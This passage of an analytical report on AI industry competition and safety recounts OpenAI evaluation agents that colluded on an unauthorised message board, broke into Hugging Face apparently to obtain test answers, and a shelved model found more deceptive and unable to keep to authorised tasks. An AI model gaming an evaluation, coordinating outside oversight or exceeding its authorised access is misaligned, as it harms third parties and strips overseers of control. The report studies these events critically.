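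Habryka and Mowshowitz argue that a company which withdraws a promise should lose some trust, though they do not think Anthropic should have kept an unworkable policy. This matters for competition because an agreement between rivals depends on each believing that the others will keep their word once doing so becomes expensive. Mowshowitz also predicted that Anthropic would not pause for an extended period at significant cost, and offered to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever did.

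### OpenAI's clause and its testing times

OpenAI had adopted its own exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The exception lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

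These conditions make the clause stricter than a general permission to follow the least careful company. Its weakness is the judgement that one more risky model makes little difference. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a serious attack each year, and each further company that lowers its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each of those companies can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after four of them the risk has nearly doubled, to 1.8%. Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' market experiment used much the same excuse, cancelling vaccine donations because someone else would have done so anyway.

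In the same month, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that employees and outside testers now had days to examine a new model, down from months, and that the company was under pressure to keep its competitive edge. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

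Shorter tests can be just as good if a computer now does in an hour what used to take a person a week. But automation does not shorten work that requires experts to explore a model and notice problems nobody thought to test for, as the GPT-4o update had shown by the end of that month. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, and their account is consistent with the Washington Post's earlier report that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week. But they were anonymous, and some may have wanted more time for their own work. Internal schedules showing which tests OpenAI dropped, and why, would be better evidence.

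### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing an AI system can cause harm if the company loses control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation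 that they were trying to get the answers to the test. On either account, the agents pursued a score by means their developers did not want, so the objective was poorly specified and the oversight was too weak to stop them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents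 more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

In a statement to the Associated Press, OpenAI objected that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company also pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI's reply is consistent with two explanations. The cause could be technical, since nobody yet knows how to make agents reliably obey, or it could be a race that leads all the laboratories to run powerful agents before they can supervise them.

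In the opening pages of the complaint, Bonta blames growth and speed and does not mention a competitor. He does not have to prove that there was one, because California's Unfair Competition Law, despite its name, prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, even by a company without rivals.

The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), far too little to affect the decisions of a company this size. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta has also asked the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how OpenAI works.

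Competition is a less direct explanation here than in the case of a rushed launch. The agents were experimental and OpenAI was not selling them, so it would have lost no customers by pausing the evaluation. Rivalry could have contributed only through pressure to do research quickly, for example if managers had refused to delay experiments for fear of falling behind. After the attack, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It did not wait for its rivals to do the same, so competition evidently did not rule out at least some of these precautions, although their importance was clearer after the attack than before it.

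### Models held back in a close race

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the break-in, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. The company had intended to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks that users had authorised.

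OpenAI held back a model even though its rival Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos that month. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces every company to release whatever it has. The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

The threat of legal action may have made OpenAI more cautious. Bonta had announced an investigation of the company in September and subpoenaed it two days after the Reuters report. A company under investigation for one loss of control has a strong reason not to sell a model it knows is less obedient. Expected liability has the same effect in the two-firm game.

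On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Nolan's headline refers to the release, but the article and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both describe a delay in training. Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

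This is an early test of Mowshowitz's prediction, though whether six weeks is an "extended" pause is debatable, and its cost to Anthropic is unclear. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could mean that investors did not expect the delay to let rivals overtake the company, but other news may also have affected the price. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. Investors may also have read the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful.

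The share sale prospectus supports the opposite conclusion if the data storage rule helped to slow Anthropic's growth, as Mowshowitz believes. But postponing a model nobody has seen may harm business less at first than a rule that inconveniences existing customers. Investors' reaction to a six-week delay is therefore a poor guide to their reaction to a year-long pause.

### Rules for every company at once

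Williams and Freund had argued in March that if Anthropic really faced a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei did so that autumn. The first essay, in September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments to control the pace of development, and coordination with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed legislation based on five principles:

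1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Independent organisations would test and audit them.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from building ever more capable successors without adequate human control.
5. The industry as a whole would develop frontier AI at a slower pace.

The speed limit Anthropic wants in law would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait on its own. As with Meta's settlement, the difference indicates how much further a company says it would go if its rivals had to do the same. The measure is rough because Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as a beginning and may lengthen the wait.

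Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, an idea the essay calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for staff, but it rests on the recollection of a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion. Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field.

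Critics suspect that the proposed rules would protect the companies asking for them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). A rule with a fixed cost can favor large companies even if nobody intends it to. An audit costing $10 million a year would equal about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but a fifth of the annual revenue of a startup that earns $50 million.

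Sacks objected in particular to a proposed threshold based on the computation used to train a model. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, while leading models take roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). It would therefore reach companies whose models use only a hundredth as much computation as the leading ones. If the aim is to slow a race between the leaders, a higher threshold would do so with less harm to small competitors. A low one makes more sense if smaller models are also dangerous. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs.

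Other critics agree about the problem but distrust the AI companies proposing solutions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investment makes AI more dangerous, but notes that in September Anthropic was winning that race and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A common slowdown would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. The journalist Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, as long as Anthropic and OpenAI do not design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response to Amodei's appeal outside Anthropic as chilly, although leaders of other large AI companies called for limits at about the same time.

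A rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. A ban on false advertising, for example, also benefits honest competitors. The proposal is better judged by who would write the standards, whether they would burden the leading companies, and whether a newcomer could meet them. Speed limits would slow the leaders, which counts against the charge of capture, while expensive audits with a low threshold would strengthen it.

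Sacks had proposed an alternative in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down on their own, without asking for anything in return, if they were worried, and that he preferred product liability to government approval. Liability would apply to every company at once and would not require regulators to decide in advance which models are safe. But after a catastrophe, victims might be unable to prove who harmed them, or the company might be unable to pay.

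### A reason, an excuse or both

If a company is less careful only because of its rivals, it should become more careful when it has a lead, and it should welcome a rule that binds every company. Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 largely fits this description. It delayed a model when observers thought it was ahead, and it asked for a law that would also delay its own later models. Fear of falling behind therefore seems to be a real reason for at least some of its decisions.

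Competitive pressure does not explain everything. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, no careless rival had yet put it in the position it feared, and the person who led the rewrite put other reasons first. Competition also had little to do with how many loss-of-control incidents OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI could have published the number without slowing its research. The bad publicity might have driven away customers or strengthened a lawsuit, but a monopolist would also have feared the lawsuit.

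A company can make this argument sincerely and still use it as an excuse, because each company judges for itself whether the argument applies. Anthropic assesses its own lead and its rivals' safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether a competitor's release has changed the risks. Both have a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic has accepted a partial remedy. According to Karnofsky, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, its risk report must compare the model's abilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. If the report also named the rival Anthropic was worried about and estimated how long Anthropic could delay, outsiders could later check whether that rival had been so close.

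## What experts and AI workers report

Court files and company policies cover only decisions that someone wrote down and that later became public. Researchers can also ask people who study or build AI about the effects of competition. Their answers cover everyday decisions that never end up in court, but they record what people believe, which may differ from what happened.

### How experts rate competition as a risk

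*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The panel of 272 experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Members came from 37 countries. To join, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk.

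Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If an expert gave 10% to minor harm, 45% to substantial, 30% to severe and 15% to catastrophic, the severity score would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5.

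Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tying with two other risks for the highest score among the 24 risks. The table shows the four highest-rated risks. The last column covers a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks.

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
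| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Precautions cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, and by roughly two fifths for the other three. The experts may therefore think competition is easier to control than the others. One suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police each other. Another expected companies to release models they knew would probably cause great harm, as car and chemical makers had done with their products.

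The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6% and overlaps those of the other three risks, so the order of the four risks in that column is uncertain.

Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who study AI races probably tend to think that races matter. When all the experts could pick the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most popular choices. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Only nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, so few had seen deployment decisions there firsthand.

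The ratings also depend on what the experts already assumed about cause and effect. One expert ruled out minor harm, reasoning that chatbots had already played a part in suicides, cited the death of Adam Raine, and considered competition a major factor. No court has established that link. Many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and one co-author, The Anh Han, also co-wrote *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, so agreement between the panel and the race models does not independently confirm either.

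### What holds back the people who build AI

Early interview studies found that work on fairness and ethics often lost out to commercial goals. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and judged success by measures that gave this work little credit. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and to justify work whose benefits were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on.

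These accounts do not settle whether competition set the launch dates, because employees often learn a date without learning the reason for it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well, and in surveys this was often the most common obstacle. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex. That seldom works, because a hiring model can often infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football team. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant.

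Poorly trained staff could release a biased model even at a company with no rivals and plenty of time. But training staff takes time and money, so a company in a hurry may skip it. Respondents who blame a lack of training may therefore be describing an effect of competition without knowing it.

Practice has also improved. In the earlier studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised, and one company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Studies published since 2023 describe more regular procedures and specialised jobs, and some employers count good model documentation among their staff's key performance indicators. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

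This improvement continued after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a race to sell generative AI. Competition therefore does not always displace such work, though it may have slowed the improvement. Regulation is one possible explanation for the progress, since European practitioners often attributed their awareness to data protection law. Practitioners still find it hard to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly, and medical experts who advise AI companies worry that the push to reach the market conflicts with patient care.

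Almost all of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review rely on what people said. Interviews were used in 106, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28, with an average of about 200. Only two ran controlled experiments. The review also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers. Those studies could help show whether people in organisations without competitors report the same obstacles.

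The wording of a question can also influence the answer. The interview guide for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, includes a suggested question about how "business pressures, such as speed to market," affect efforts to develop generative AI responsibly. A manager who had never noticed such an effect would have to reject the question's premise. An open question about what caused the last delay or dropped check would produce stronger evidence.

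### Growth as a goal

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one condition and compare decisions. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson with more than 400 people in total. Participants read about a company that had to choose between an AI system's performance and its fairness or explainability. In one version, a digital marketing and retail company aimed to lead its field and rank among the biggest. In another, it wanted to maintain its position as a well-regarded firm.

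When the company wanted to grow, participants were more willing to compromise on responsible AI and considered it less important that the company's AI system be inclusive and not discriminate unfairly. This suggests that a company's goals can change what its employees consider acceptable, as well as what they do.

The experiments varied the company's ambition, not the number of its rivals. Wanting to lead a market implies that it has other competitors, but a company with many competitors may be content with its position. The participants were also deciding for an imaginary company, so they did not risk losing a job or being sued. UNSW Business School reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

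### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

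The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, was conspicuously missing.

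Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed by then. Some may have disagreed, while others may not have seen the letter. Anthropic's higher share may partly reflect the company's own position. In June it had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees could sign without contradicting their employer. But a wish to please managers cannot explain every signature, because 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the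 list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed many people in the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy expert Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. According to Mowshowitz, the letter's wording was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign. The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for preparing to slow down, but not how much harm each signatory thought competition was doing.

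Seventy of the first signatories added comments, and some were more specific about competition. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that it feels as if competition constrains AI companies "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets only brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", but did not consider the current pace dangerous.

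These comments are more credible than a chief executive's appeal for common rules, because the employees signed their names to criticism that includes their employers. But none of the three identifies a test that a company skipped or a product it released too early, so the comments describe pressure to cut corners without establishing that any company did.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports disagreement among the signatories, including three at OpenAI. David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Alex Zhao thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and saw a much greater threat in an arms race with China. If Zhao is right, an American company with no domestic rivals would still feel much of the competitive pressure.

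The letter is about the speed of research, so it is only indirect evidence about the release of biased or opaque products. A bank that buys credit software faces different competitors and different risks from a company that automates AI research.

### Perceived pressure and its effects

In September 2026, industry insiders told Axios that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) names two of the people interviewed, neither of whom works at a frontier AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees of AI companies, described continuous discussion inside the companies about whether they should stop. He does not believe that AI can be scaled up safely. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks people can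 work out how to scale it safely.

Kokotajlo knows the industry well but is not an independent check on the race models. He runs the AI Futures Project, which supplied the worked example behind Gan's estimates of how much of the haste is due to rivalry.

Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Mills argues that frontier companies must outpace their competitors to earn a return on that money. A monopolist that had raised as much would also face pressure from investors to sell quickly, although its customers could not leave for a cheaper rival. Employees of a company that faces pressure from both investors and competitors may find it hard to say which led the company to shorten a test.

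People may overstate the role of competition because blaming it lets engineers avoid accusing their managers and lets managers avoid admitting to poor planning. But employees can also underestimate it. If executives bring a launch forward because of a rival and do not explain why, staff may remember only an unreasonable deadline.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals can still affect what companies do. In Ziegler and colleagues' market experiment, people who expected more active competitors made more harmful trades. A manager who wrongly believes a rival is about to launch may likewise shorten testing. Reliable information about the rival's plans could then prevent the harm without changing the number of competitors.
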